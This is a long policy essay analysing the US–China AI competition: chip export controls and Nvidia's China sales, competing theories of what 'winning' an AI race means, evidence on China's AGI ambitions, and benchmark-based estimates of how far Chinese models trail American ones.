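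The policy reversed in November 2026. Huang resigned after admitting to a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of passing Nvidia chips to China. He returned 11 days later at Trump's urging. While he was away, Nvidia announced that it was "no longer shipping" the H200 to China, according to the Associated Press article *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (ABC News, 2026). Huang denies sharing sensitive information, and investigators have not established that any chips were diverted.

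The same month, BIS restricted Chinese companies' renting of chips abroad. Under its rule, in force since 19 November, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or a parent in China. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million points on the government's scale of processing performance. An H200 scores a little under 16,000, so the limit is roughly 760 of them, a small fraction of what a frontier laboratory uses. Data centres that are linked to work as one are counted together, so an operator can't stay under the limit by splitting a cluster between buildings. Data centres already serving large Chinese customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil,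 with an exception for American companies.

Congress may now write some of this into law. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that on 8 December a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, containing three chip measures. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips. A second measure would make companies track their chips to prevent smuggling, and the MATCH Act would press allies to sell China less chipmaking equipment. Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under Biden, told the reporters that the bill would ban Blackwell sales to China for 18 months and require licences for remote access. The House had not yet voted on the bill.

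Congress left preemption of state AI laws out of the same annual bill in 2025, so the race argument seems to do better there when its target is China. But Congress also dropped a chip measure that year, the GAIN AI Act, after Nvidia lobbied against it. The act would have given American buyers priority over Chinese ones. Chow reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026) that lawmakers added the three current measures in July 2026, before the Huang scandal. Shepardson and Freifeld say the scandal gave the measures momentum. The scandal probably weakened the opposition more than any improvement in the argument did, because the argument had hardly changed since 2025.

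### Denying chips or selling them

The Senate Banking Committee heard both uses of the argument on 3 December 2026. Its Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said "Losing this race is not an option" and wanted the door to China "slammed shut", according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). Huang agreed in his *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) that "America must win the global AI competition", but his first principle for winning it was that the world should build its AI infrastructure on American technology.

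Anthropic and others who would deny China chips reason roughly as follows:

1. Computing power largely decides how good a model a laboratory can train and how many copies it can run, including copies that help with AI research.
2. Chinese factories can't yet make enough comparable chips, because they lack the most advanced machines.
3. Without foreign chips and machines, Chinese laboratories will therefore stay behind for several years.
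4. Powerful AI will arrive within those years, and whoever has it first will gain a decisive strategic advantage.

Dario Amodei concluded in July 2026 that "we should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China." Export controls would also help protect the American lead during the slowdown he proposed that September.

Nvidia and David Sacks have a different chain in mind:

1. China will learn to make competitive chips whatever the United States does.
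2. A ban gives Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, a home market without Nvidia in it, and the revenue pays for better chips and more production.
3. Programmers write software to suit the chips they have, so Chinese developers who leave Nvidia will build tools for Huawei's chips.
4. Huawei will then sell chips and tools together abroad, and the world will come to run on Chinese technology.

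Huang compares this with the loss of 5G, the current generation of mobile networks, to Huawei. "We cannot make the same mistake," he told House committees in December, as quoted in EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). He doesn't want to sell China every chip, and he also believes Americans should get the most advanced chips first and be able to get more of them than anyone else. The practical dispute is therefore over how far a chip must lag behind the best ones before it can be sold to China.

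The best evidence for denying China advanced chips is how hard Chinese companies try to get them. They rented them abroad, and when Beijing let them apply for H200s in July 2026, analysts told the South China Morning Post that the purpose was to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" (Feng's *Game-changer?*, 2026). Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, who had no reason to exaggerate the effect of American policy, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

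Critics of denying chips to China usually point to DeepSeek's R1. DeepSeek reported training the model underneath R1 on about 2,000 H800s, one of the slower chips Nvidia made to fit under the 2022 limits and could sell legally for a year. R1 is then evidence that the first limits were too loose and that clever engineers can do a lot with second-rate chips, but it is little evidence of what they could do with none. Phenomenal World argues that either the ban worked and DeepSeek didn't need American chips, or DeepSeek got them anyway and the ban failed. This leaves out the possibility that DeepSeek used American chips that the limits allowed.

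The best evidence for selling chips to China is the growth of China's own chip industry. Chinese chips already dominated the Chinese market by the time the first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent in August 2026, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Huang can fairly say he predicted this. But Beijing had made chip self-sufficiency a national aim by 2015, seven years before the controls, so some of that growth would have happened anyway.

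Beijing's conduct is the harder problem for Huang and Sacks, because their plan works only if China lets itself become dependent on American chips. Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20 and then rationed the H200, even though those companies were short of computing power. H200 sales to customers based in China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to July 2026, and Nvidia told investors that Chinese restrictions had kept it from selling all that its licences allowed. Chinese officials might have been less wary of a supplier that Washington had never cut off, but after four years of controls they have little reason to trust an American promise to keep selling.

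Sacks's positions on AI rules and chip sales are also hard to reconcile. He opposes the rules because the United States is only months ahead, yet he favours selling chips that could help China catch up. He can make the two consistent by defining victory as diffusion, but then a few months' lead in models matters less, and so does any part of that lead the United States might lose to a safety rule.

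Both forecasts about China could come true, since a ban on chip sales might slow its laboratories for five years but leave it with a stronger chip industry in fifteen. Whether to sell then depends largely on when powerful AI arrives. In 2025 Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, said that events had "effectively proven wrong" the belief that AGI was close, and that the belief did harm. If he is right, selling chips to China is at least reasonable. Selling is much harder to defend if Amodei is right that AI systems have been speeding up their own development since the summer of 2026.

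The two theories also predict different things about Huawei. If Huang is right, Huawei should be selling large numbers of AI chips outside China within a few years, to buyers who could have bought Nvidia's. The evidence would favour denial if Huawei still can't meet demand in China and Chinese laboratories fall further behind once the November rule ends their access to rented chips. A frontier model trained entirely on Chinese chips would count against both policies, because denial would have failed to hold China back and China would have little reason left to buy from Nvidia.

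## Is there a race, and what would count as winning it?

Anthropic and Nvidia disagree about selling chips to China largely because they have different ideas of what the prize is. The first premise of the race argument is that the United States and China are competing for a prize that goes largely to whoever is first. Whether that is true depends on which prize is meant.

### Races, arms races and other contests

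A race has two or more parties pursuing the same goal, and a reward for reaching it first that latecomers don't get. Ordinary commercial rivalry has no finish line, and a company in second place can make good profits for decades and later overtake the leader. In a diffusion contest, the reward depends mostly on how widely people use the technology.

"Arms race" has a narrower meaning. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, uses Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, in which two or more countries of roughly comparable strength raise their military spending abnormally fast because of each other. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5% a year after inflation and arms-race growth at more than 10%. The United States and China arguably met the other conditions, but Scharre found the spending fell far short. One estimate of American military AI research spending for 2020 was $5 billion,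 or 0.7% of the Pentagon's budget.

The Pentagon's own, narrower AI budget request grew by about 31% a year between 2021 and 2024. This does not by itself show an arms race, because Wallace's thresholds apply to total military spending and AI made up only about 0.2% of the Pentagon's 2024 request. China's announced defence budget rose by 7.2% a year from 2023 to 2025, which is fast but below Wallace's threshold.

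Schmid, Diehl and Reuter (2025), in *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“*, prefer the term "geopolitical innovation race", which they base on 34 strategy papers from China, the United States and the European Union. They distinguish it from an arms race in four ways. Both sides can gain, for example from common technical standards. The competitors are networks of companies, universities and ministries. These competitors want growth and status as well as security. Their governments mostly describe AI as a key technology for the economy and only occasionally as a weapon. This account fairly describes how governments wrote about AI before ChatGPT, since the strategy papers cited in the summary date from 2017 to 2021. But it can't show whether there is a prize for coming first, because governments could be wrong about that.

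The competition between American companies best fits the definition of a race. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all want to build AGI, and each worries that another will get there first. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China in 2025 that the race to AGI is between American companies, which use fear of Chinese AGI to justify it. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) sees two "barely controlled" races, one between a handful of companies and one between the superpowers. Whether the superpowers are in a race depends on what would count as winning it.

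### Superintelligence and the decisive lead

The best-known case for a race to superintelligence is Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, quote it at length in their account of what they call the "dominance doctrine". It runs roughly as follows:

1. AI systems learn to do most AI research, so the supply of human researchers no longer limits progress.
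2. Progress becomes so fast that a lead of "mere months" separates roughly human-level AI from AI that is far better than any human.
3. The leader uses this AI to invent weapons and mass-produce them. Aschenbrenner imagines superhuman hacking, billions of drones, and robot factories that build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile.
4. The rival's nuclear weapons no longer deter an attack, and the leader can disarm it or dictate terms.

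If China won this race, its government could impose its will on the United States and nobody could reverse the result. Preventing a loss that bad would justify accepting many other risks, so this version gives the race argument much of its force.

One objection is that the loser would soon catch up. A Lowy Institute commentary from January 2026 predicts that Chinese laboratories would follow closely if American ones reached superintelligence, and compares this with the atomic bomb. The American monopoly on the bomb lasted four years, until the Soviet test of August 1949, and did not give the United States lasting control over the Soviet Union. Spies helped end that monopoly, and a model's weights are easier to steal than a bomb factory. Aschenbrenner urged American laboratories to tighten their security because of this risk.

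Nuclear deterrence is a bigger obstacle. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* summarises the political scientist James Fearon's argument that countermeasures could protect a deterrent even against superintelligence. Deterrence also needs very few weapons to get through. China has roughly 600 warheads, so if it launched them all, a shield that stopped 99% would let about six through. An American president would have to trust an untested system to do better than that. Building the interceptors would also take factories, materials and time, however clever the design.

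People who believe a lead could be decisive reply that each month of it matters more once AI speeds up AI research. Suppose a Chinese laboratory follows the same path as an American one, six months behind. If AI capability doubles every year, the American models are about 1.4 times as capable. If it doubles every month, they are 64 times as capable. The larger gap could give one country an army that its rival cannot fight at all, rather than one that is only slightly better.

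However, the Chinese laboratory in this example would still reach the same level six months later. To make the advantage last, the leader would have to use those months to stop the other side's programme by force or threats, or its AI would have to improve the supply of chips and energy so quickly that the rival fell further behind, which is the runaway case that Amadori and colleagues describe. A lead of months would therefore settle the race only if the acceleration were very strong, the leader kept its secrets, and it was willing to coerce a nuclear power in that short time. Amodei's account of AI speeding up its own development since the summer of 2026 is evidence for the acceleration but has no bearing on the other two conditions.

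The rival might also act before the window opens. Paul Triolo, a critic of American chip controls, warns in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025) that either government might attack data centres if it thought the other was close to AGI. He adds that Beijing might move against Taiwan, where the most advanced chips are made, when it otherwise would not have. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk*, by Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, is more doubtful about preventive war, since policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and both countries have nuclear weapons. But it notes that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962.

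The case also assumes that the winner can control what it has built. If it can't, both countries lose, whichever builds it first. Aschenbrenner's answer was that a healthy lead would let the United States "cash in" part of it to get safety right, for example by putting more work into alignment while AI was improving fastest. This makes his argument awkward to use against safety rules, because on his account a lead is valuable partly because a country can give up some of it for safety.

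### Military superiority

The United States could lose the race militarily without anyone having superintelligence. Losing would then mean that American forces could no longer expect to win or deter a war, most plausibly one over Taiwan. This would be very serious, but the United States could rebuild its position later, as countries have done after falling behind in ships or aircraft.

A few months' lead in models would rarely decide this contest, because armed forces take years to buy, test and learn to use new equipment. Rushing can delay them further. Scharre gives the example of the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect. That effect caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 people, and the Osprey did not enter service until 2007. Cyberattack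 is the main exception, because armed forces can use a model that finds unknown flaws in an enemy's software almost as soon as the model is ready.

Scharre thinks military AI competition is better described as a security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself make a rival feel less safe and respond in kind. If one side lets machines make decisions so that it can react faster, the other has to do the same to keep up. Both could get the systems they wanted and still be worse off, because a war might then move too fast for their leaders to stop. He compares this with the "flash crashes" that automated trading has caused in financial markets. Nobody can pause two armies, though, the way a regulator can halt trading for a few minutes.

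### The largest share of the world's AI use

The third finish line, David Sacks's, is a world that runs on American technology. Mathew Burrows, in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, likewise argues that in most sectors deploying AI at scale matters far more than having a slightly better model. Burrows mostly cares about how thoroughly a country uses AI itself, while Sacks cares about whose AI other countries buy. Use at home is less of a contest, because a Chinese factory that uses AI well does not prevent an American factory from doing the same. Sales to a third country are closer to one, since a government that builds its data centres around Huawei's chips probably won't buy Nvidia's as well.

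If the United States lost this contest, American companies would lose revenue and the country would lose some influence. Other countries would depend on Chinese suppliers for repairs and updates, and Chinese engineers would have more say over technical standards. In the long run, falling behind in the use of a general-purpose technology can be disastrous. China's share of the world's manufacturing output fell from roughly a third in 1790 to 6% in 1900, after Europe had industrialised, according to figures Scharre cites. European countries used their wealth from industry to build military power and acquire colonies.

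But that decline took a century, and countries that started after Britain, such as Germany, became great industrial powers, so a six-month difference would hardly have mattered. An early lead might matter more in AI if customers get locked into one supplier's chips and software, as Jensen Huang fears. Even then, the leader would need to win years of contracts, and price and reliability would matter at least as much as having the best model.

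It is also hard to tell who is winning. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* suggests company revenue and market share as the most reliable measures, and notes that with so many others available, "an artful selection can present whatever story one wants." Michael Froman, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, similarly thinks the comforting view that America is ahead depends on how one defines the competition.

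### Is China racing to AGI?

The Chinese government's published plans are mostly about using AI. The State Council's AI+ Initiative of August 2025 aims for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. According to Transformer, it doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The Five-Year Plan released in March 2026 mentions AGI but promises only to "explore development paths" for it. China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. *Inside China's mind on AI* (Jim VandeHei, September 2026) also found that the government prioritizes widespread use at home that officials can monitor and steer.

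Chinese AI companies also have much less money. Transformer reports that Zhipu, one of the leading Chinese developers, had raised about $2 billion from private funding and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026), Kyle Chan writes that Americans are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres in pursuit of AGI. He thinks Chinese developers compete more on efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical machines. Their low spending is weak evidence about what they want, though. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek complained that he couldn't buy enough chips, and a company in that position will spend less on them however ambitious it is.

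Transformer also points out that the Chinese government has not pooled the country's computing power, which a state-led AGI project would require. This is good evidence that China has no such project, but it doesn't show that China isn't racing. The US government hasn't pooled American computing power either, and OpenAI is still trying to build AGI. Chinese companies regularly publish their model weights, which is stronger evidence that China isn't racing, because a country that expected to dominate the world through its best models would be unwise to give them to its rival. The companies may stop publishing weights if they take the lead.

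The companies' leaders say openly that they want AGI. Liang has called it DeepSeek's goal, and Zhipu's leaders have stated the same ambition. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, made AGI his company's primary objective in early 2025 and that September called it only a step towards superintelligence. American executives say such things partly to attract investors and staff, and Chinese executives have the same reasons to exaggerate.

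Researchers at CSET, a Georgetown University centre that studies security and technology, argue that the Chinese state is spreading AI through the economy but "has by no means de-emphasized" AGI. It supports several routes to AGI at once, including large language models, brain-inspired systems, and "embodied" AI, which learns by acting in the physical world. Transformer treats China's interest in embodied AI as a sign that it is not in the American race, whereas CSET treats it as a different way of competing. Both could be right. If factory robots turn out to be the way to AGI, a policy of adoption would also be an AGI policy, even if it was not intended as one.

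China's government has put money into the technologies that a race would need. It created a 344 billion yuan ($47 billion) chip fund in May 2024, and in March 2025 it announced a venture fund that is supposed to attract a trillion yuan ($138 billion) over 20 years for AI and other advanced technologies. These sums are spread over many years and projects, and the biggest American technology companies spend more in a single year. A government would also want its own chips to protect itself from sanctions, so neither fund shows that Beijing is aiming for AGI.

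China's armed forces also want AI. Their doctrine calls for "intelligentised" warfare, and Reuters found in 2025 that the military had sought DeepSeek's models in several tenders. Triolo writes that the companies building China's most advanced models are civilian, with little or no link to the military, but such links matter less when any army can run an open-weight model without asking the developer. The doctrine and tenders are evidence of the kind of military competition Scharre describes, but they add little to the case that China is racing to superintelligence.

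### Evidence from late 2026

The evidence has shifted somewhat during 2026. In June, *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese developers were trying to close the gap in self-improving AI. By November, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist was calling recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI, "a very plain idea". The post's author thinks Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but are not yet convinced about superintelligence. Aschenbrenner's case depends on self-improvement, so a company can move towards his finish line without sharing his beliefs about what would follow.

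Officials have begun to discuss the idea too. In mid-November the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published a warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Some readers think the warning reflects only the journal's view. If the leadership shares it, there is one less reason to think China won't race, because a government that believes in an intelligence explosion can see how valuable being first might be. That government would also have reason to fear winning, since the AI it built could threaten human survival.

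Public documents might not reveal a Chinese AGI project. China built its first atomic bomb in secret, and a government that wanted a decisive advantage would be unlikely to announce its plans. But Beijing usually publishes its industrial targets, because provinces and companies need to know what to work towards, so the lack of a published AGI target is some evidence that there isn't one. A secret project would also need hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, which Chinese companies are short of. Outsiders would probably notice chips and researchers being diverted before they saw any document.

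On the present evidence, several Chinese companies are trying to build AGI, while the state mainly wants adoption, economic growth and independence from foreign suppliers. There is little sign that China's leaders are racing to superintelligence. Rendall and his co-authors reached much the same conclusion in October 2026, though they said only that China does not "yet" appear bent on it.

### The "dangerous fiction"

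Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, calls the race to a decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction". Without denying that the United States and China compete in AI, he argues that American companies and officials have mistakenly attributed their own goal to China, and that acting on this mistake could push China into such a race. He and Loke cite Chinese policy advisers who doubt that AGI is imminent and leaders who have not made it a national priority.

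The thesis has held up well as a description of Chinese policy up to 2025. Its weakness is that much of the evidence concerns intentions, which can change faster than laboratories can be built. Derek Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, recalls that experts long insisted China was not "AGI-pilled", or convinced of AGI's importance. That claim would have been harder to make about Chinese companies by the end of 2026. Aschenbrenner was in any case worried about what would happen "if and when" the Communist Party mobilised, and a China with strong laboratories and its own chips could do so quickly.

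A second reply is that China could reach a dangerous level of AI without racing for it. If Zhipu built a self-improving model to win customers, the Chinese government could take control of it the following week. The American officials who had feared Chinese superintelligence would have been right to fear it, even though there had been no race until then.

Ó hÉigeartaigh partly accepts this. In a passage Amadori and colleagues quote, he calls it "plausible" that AI will at some point let the leader consolidate its advantage indefinitely and turn it into a lasting global one. So he disagrees with Aschenbrenner mainly about whether China is now seeking a decisive lead, and less about whether such a lead is possible. American policymakers can accept his reading of Beijing and still want to stay ahead as a precaution, but they have to weigh the value of that precaution against the risk that it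 will start the race it is meant to protect against.

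## How far behind is China?

The second premise of the race argument is that the American lead is small enough to lose, and opinion about its size swung widely in the second half of 2026. In July, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had jumped into the top tier of global AI. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, titled a report "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. But on 8 December, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held all top ten places in the testing firm Artificial Analysis's ranking. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, came twelfth, according to Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), whose title asks whether the gap has widened again.

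Most estimates from 2026 that convert test scores into time put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind. The lead has probably grown since October. These estimates cover only released models, and comparisons of chips, money, researchers or customers give quite different results.

### Score gaps

The most quoted figure comes from Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly statistical report. In its 2025 edition, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3% in January 2024 and by 1.7% in February 2025. The lead was 2.7% in the 2026 edition, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026), so China did not close the remaining gap over the next year.

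The scores come from Arena, a website where people type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players, on which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. The scale's zero point is arbitrary, so percentage differences between ratings mean very little. A model rated 1,500 is 2.7% ahead of one rated 1,460 and should win about 56% of their contests. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the lead would shrink to 1.6%, but the better model should still win about 56% of the time. Visitors also vote for answers they enjoy reading, and few ask questions hard enough to separate the best models.

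Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research group, tracks the gap on LiveBench, a collection of tests. According to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), the gap averaged 10% to 15% over the previous year and was 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June. In October the state newspaper China Daily reported a gap of around 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Test scores can't exceed 100%, so once the leader answers nearly everything correctly, it can't pull further ahead and any improvement by the follower narrows the gap. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) also warn against measuring models from every period with a single set of benchmarks, because each benchmark is a product of its era.

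Artificial Analysis replaced its tests on 27 October 2026. Tests with unpublished questions or answers now make up 60% of its index, up from 45%. Four complex tasks that a model must carry out largely on its own make up 55%, with some overlap between the two groups. Chinese models did badly on these four tasks. In a test of independent research, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13%.

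On the new tests, the gap between the best American and Chinese models grew from 12 points to 18 in about five weeks. The best American score rose from 58 to 65 after all three American companies released new models in November, while the best Chinese score rose from 46 to 47. That is a real widening, but over a short period, and one strong Chinese release could reverse much of it. Huxiu emphasises a larger increase, from 4 points in January to 18 in December, but the January figure comes from the old tests.

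### Turning scores into months

A Chinese model's lag is the time between its release and that of the first American model to reach its score. The *Epoch Capabilities Index*, from the research institute Epoch AI, is useful for measuring this because it combines many benchmarks into one scale. Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released on 6 November 2025, scored 145.05. The first American model above that score was OpenAI's o3, released on 16 April 2025, with 146.76. Kimi was therefore a little under seven months behind.

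Because companies release models in jumps, the American model that "first reached" a score has usually overshot it. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, describes three ways of handling this:

- Use the next American model above the Chinese score, as in the example, which tends to understate the lag.
- Use the next one below, which tends to overstate it. For Kimi that is Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, from late March 2025, and the lag becomes more than seven months.
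- Fit smooth lines to both countries' scores and measure the distance between them, which the author prefers.

A cruder method is to divide the score gap by the usual pace of progress, which Epoch AI puts at 14 points a year since September 2024. When Kimi appeared, the best American model, GPT-5 Pro, was 5.3 points ahead, which works out to four and a half months. Twelve days later Google released Gemini 3 Pro, and the same calculation gave nearly eight months. People who announce that China has caught up or fallen behind are often making this kind of calculation just after a new model is released.

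Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months. OpenAI paid for one of Epoch's mathematics benchmarks, but that gives the institute no obvious reason to misstate China's lag. For 2026, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) compared open-weight models, the best of which are mostly Chinese, with closed ones and found an average lag of four months and 8 points. At the older pace, models would have taken almost seven months to gain 8 points, so the frontier seems to have been moving faster in early 2026.

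### The same model on different tests

The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) made the most detailed public estimate of China's lag. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields, weighting each field equally. It used a statistical model like those used to score exams, in which an AI model of ability θ has a 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)) chance of solving a task of difficulty δ, or 50% when the two are equal. CAISI then chose the abilities and difficulties that best fitted the results. This method works better than averaging when scores approach the maximum, because a correct answer to a hard question is stronger evidence of ability than a correct answer to a question every model gets right.

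CAISI (2026) rated DeepSeek V4 at 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, that difference means GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. The closest match to DeepSeek V4 was GPT-5, released about eight months earlier. But on the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose for its own technical report, the model was about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old. CAISI's scores on individual tests show where the difference comes from:

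| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| GPQA-Diamond (advanced science questions) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, not public) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language, not public) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
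| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

DeepSeek outperformed a two-month-old American model in mathematics but fell well short of it on the two private tests. Tuning is one likely reason, since developers can train a model on problems resembling a public benchmark, which raises its score more than its general ability. DeepSeek may also have been weaker at the long tasks and unfamiliar puzzles in the private tests.

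CAISI has interests of its own. It is part of NIST, which calls it a key part of efforts to "secure and advance American leadership in AI", and the Commerce Department, which oversees NIST, also writes the chip rules. It is hard to say which way this would bias the result, since a long lag suggests the rules are working and a short one helps to justify stricter rules. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond. But outsiders can't repeat its private tests, which it withholds to keep developers from training on them.

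Kimi K3 had an even wider spread of results three months later. It scored 1,679 on Arena's front-end coding ranking, against 1,631 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to Counterpoint Research's *Moonshot AI Kimi K3 shockwave*. That gap implies Kimi K3 would win about 57% of head-to-head comparisons. Artificial Analysis (2026) found it roughly level overall with GPT-5.5, which was about three months old. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it did not take full control of the target software in any of 41 tasks, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5.

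So Kimi K3 was ahead, three months behind or far behind, depending on the test. The coding result matters most to a website builder, but the cyber results matter more to the military version of the race argument. In mid-2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) put Zhipu's GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks, a smaller gap than the six to ten months it had measured for earlier open-weight models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the later GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind.

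### What could make the gap larger or smaller

All these tests compare released models, and American companies sometimes hold back their best. A forum post, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, argued that the gap was under two months, because Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, slightly outscored Opus 4.6, released in February. A reply pointed out that Anthropic already had its stronger Mythos model internally in February, while Moonshot had probably finished K2.6 only a couple of weeks before releasing it. On those assumptions, the gap was about six months. Nobody outside Moonshot knows whether it was holding back a stronger model, but a company short of chips and customers has less reason to delay a release.

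Distillation may also hide a larger gap. A developer sends a strong "teacher" model many questions, keeps the good answers and trains a "student" model on them. This spares the developer much of the work of discovering good answers, so its models can score well even if its own research is further behind. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to train an Alibaba model further. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes the project, drawing on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. Distillation is legal and common, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to train competitors.

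The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi's poor results at hacking. That is plausible, because the public versions of American models have safeguards against hacking requests, which leaves few good answers to copy. It is unclear how much of China's progress came from distillation. An American official told Reuters it was the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, alongside engineering, algorithms and data. Both accounts may be biased, since the American government was accusing Chinese companies of theft at the time and the developers would want credit for their progress.

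Other facts suggest that China is closer than the scores imply. A shortage of chips has forced Chinese laboratories to use efficient methods, which Kyle Chan of Brookings described to a House committee in April 2026. If the laboratories got more chips, they could apply those methods on a larger scale. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks. That price advantage may not last. On the Artificial Analysis tests in December, Zhipu's GLM-5.4 cost $5.08 per task, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored higher and cost $1.01.

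Open release also lets Chinese companies learn from one another. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, it noted that a growing number of companies were producing models among China's best, so holding back one company would not stop the rest. *Two Loops* (2026), published by USCC, the commission that proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI, argues that open AI reinforces China's industrial dominance. A country with many factories to automate and plenty of new electricity could get more out of a slightly worse model, and benchmarks for chatbots and coding agents would not measure most of that benefit.

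### Chips, money, researchers and customers

The gap in computing power is much larger than the gap in scores. The Center for Technology & Statecraft, in a report cited by Huxiu, estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic will each control the equivalent of 1.8 million Nvidia B300 chips by the end of 2026. That is five times as much as ByteDance's main AI team and more than 36 times as much as DeepSeek. DeepSeek's models are nevertheless only months behind, because the computing needed to reach a given score falls quickly as methods improve and a follower can copy the leaders. Companies also use much of their computing to serve customers, so total holdings exaggerate the difference in computing used for training.

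Estimates of national computing power depend heavily on their assumptions. IFP, a think tank that opposed selling China the B30A, a cut-down Blackwell chip, calculated that the United States would add 31 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026. The calculation assumed a US ban on all chip exports to China and no smuggling. But some H200s reached China legally, and Chinese companies rented chips abroad for most of the year.

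Counts of Chinese chip output overstate China's computing power. Huawei's Ascend 910C has roughly a third of the peak speed of Nvidia's B300, so the same number of chips provides much less computing power. Chinese factories also seem able to make more processors than they can finish, because each one needs high-bandwidth memory, which is scarce in China. China could therefore appear nearly self-sufficient by processor count while its laboratories were still short of usable chips.

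American private investment in AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025, according to the AI Index. In 2024 it was $109 billion, compared with $9 billion in China. These figures understate China's effort because they leave out most Chinese state funds and what companies such as Alibaba spend from their own profits. They also don't adjust for the fact that engineering costs less in Hangzhou than in San Francisco.

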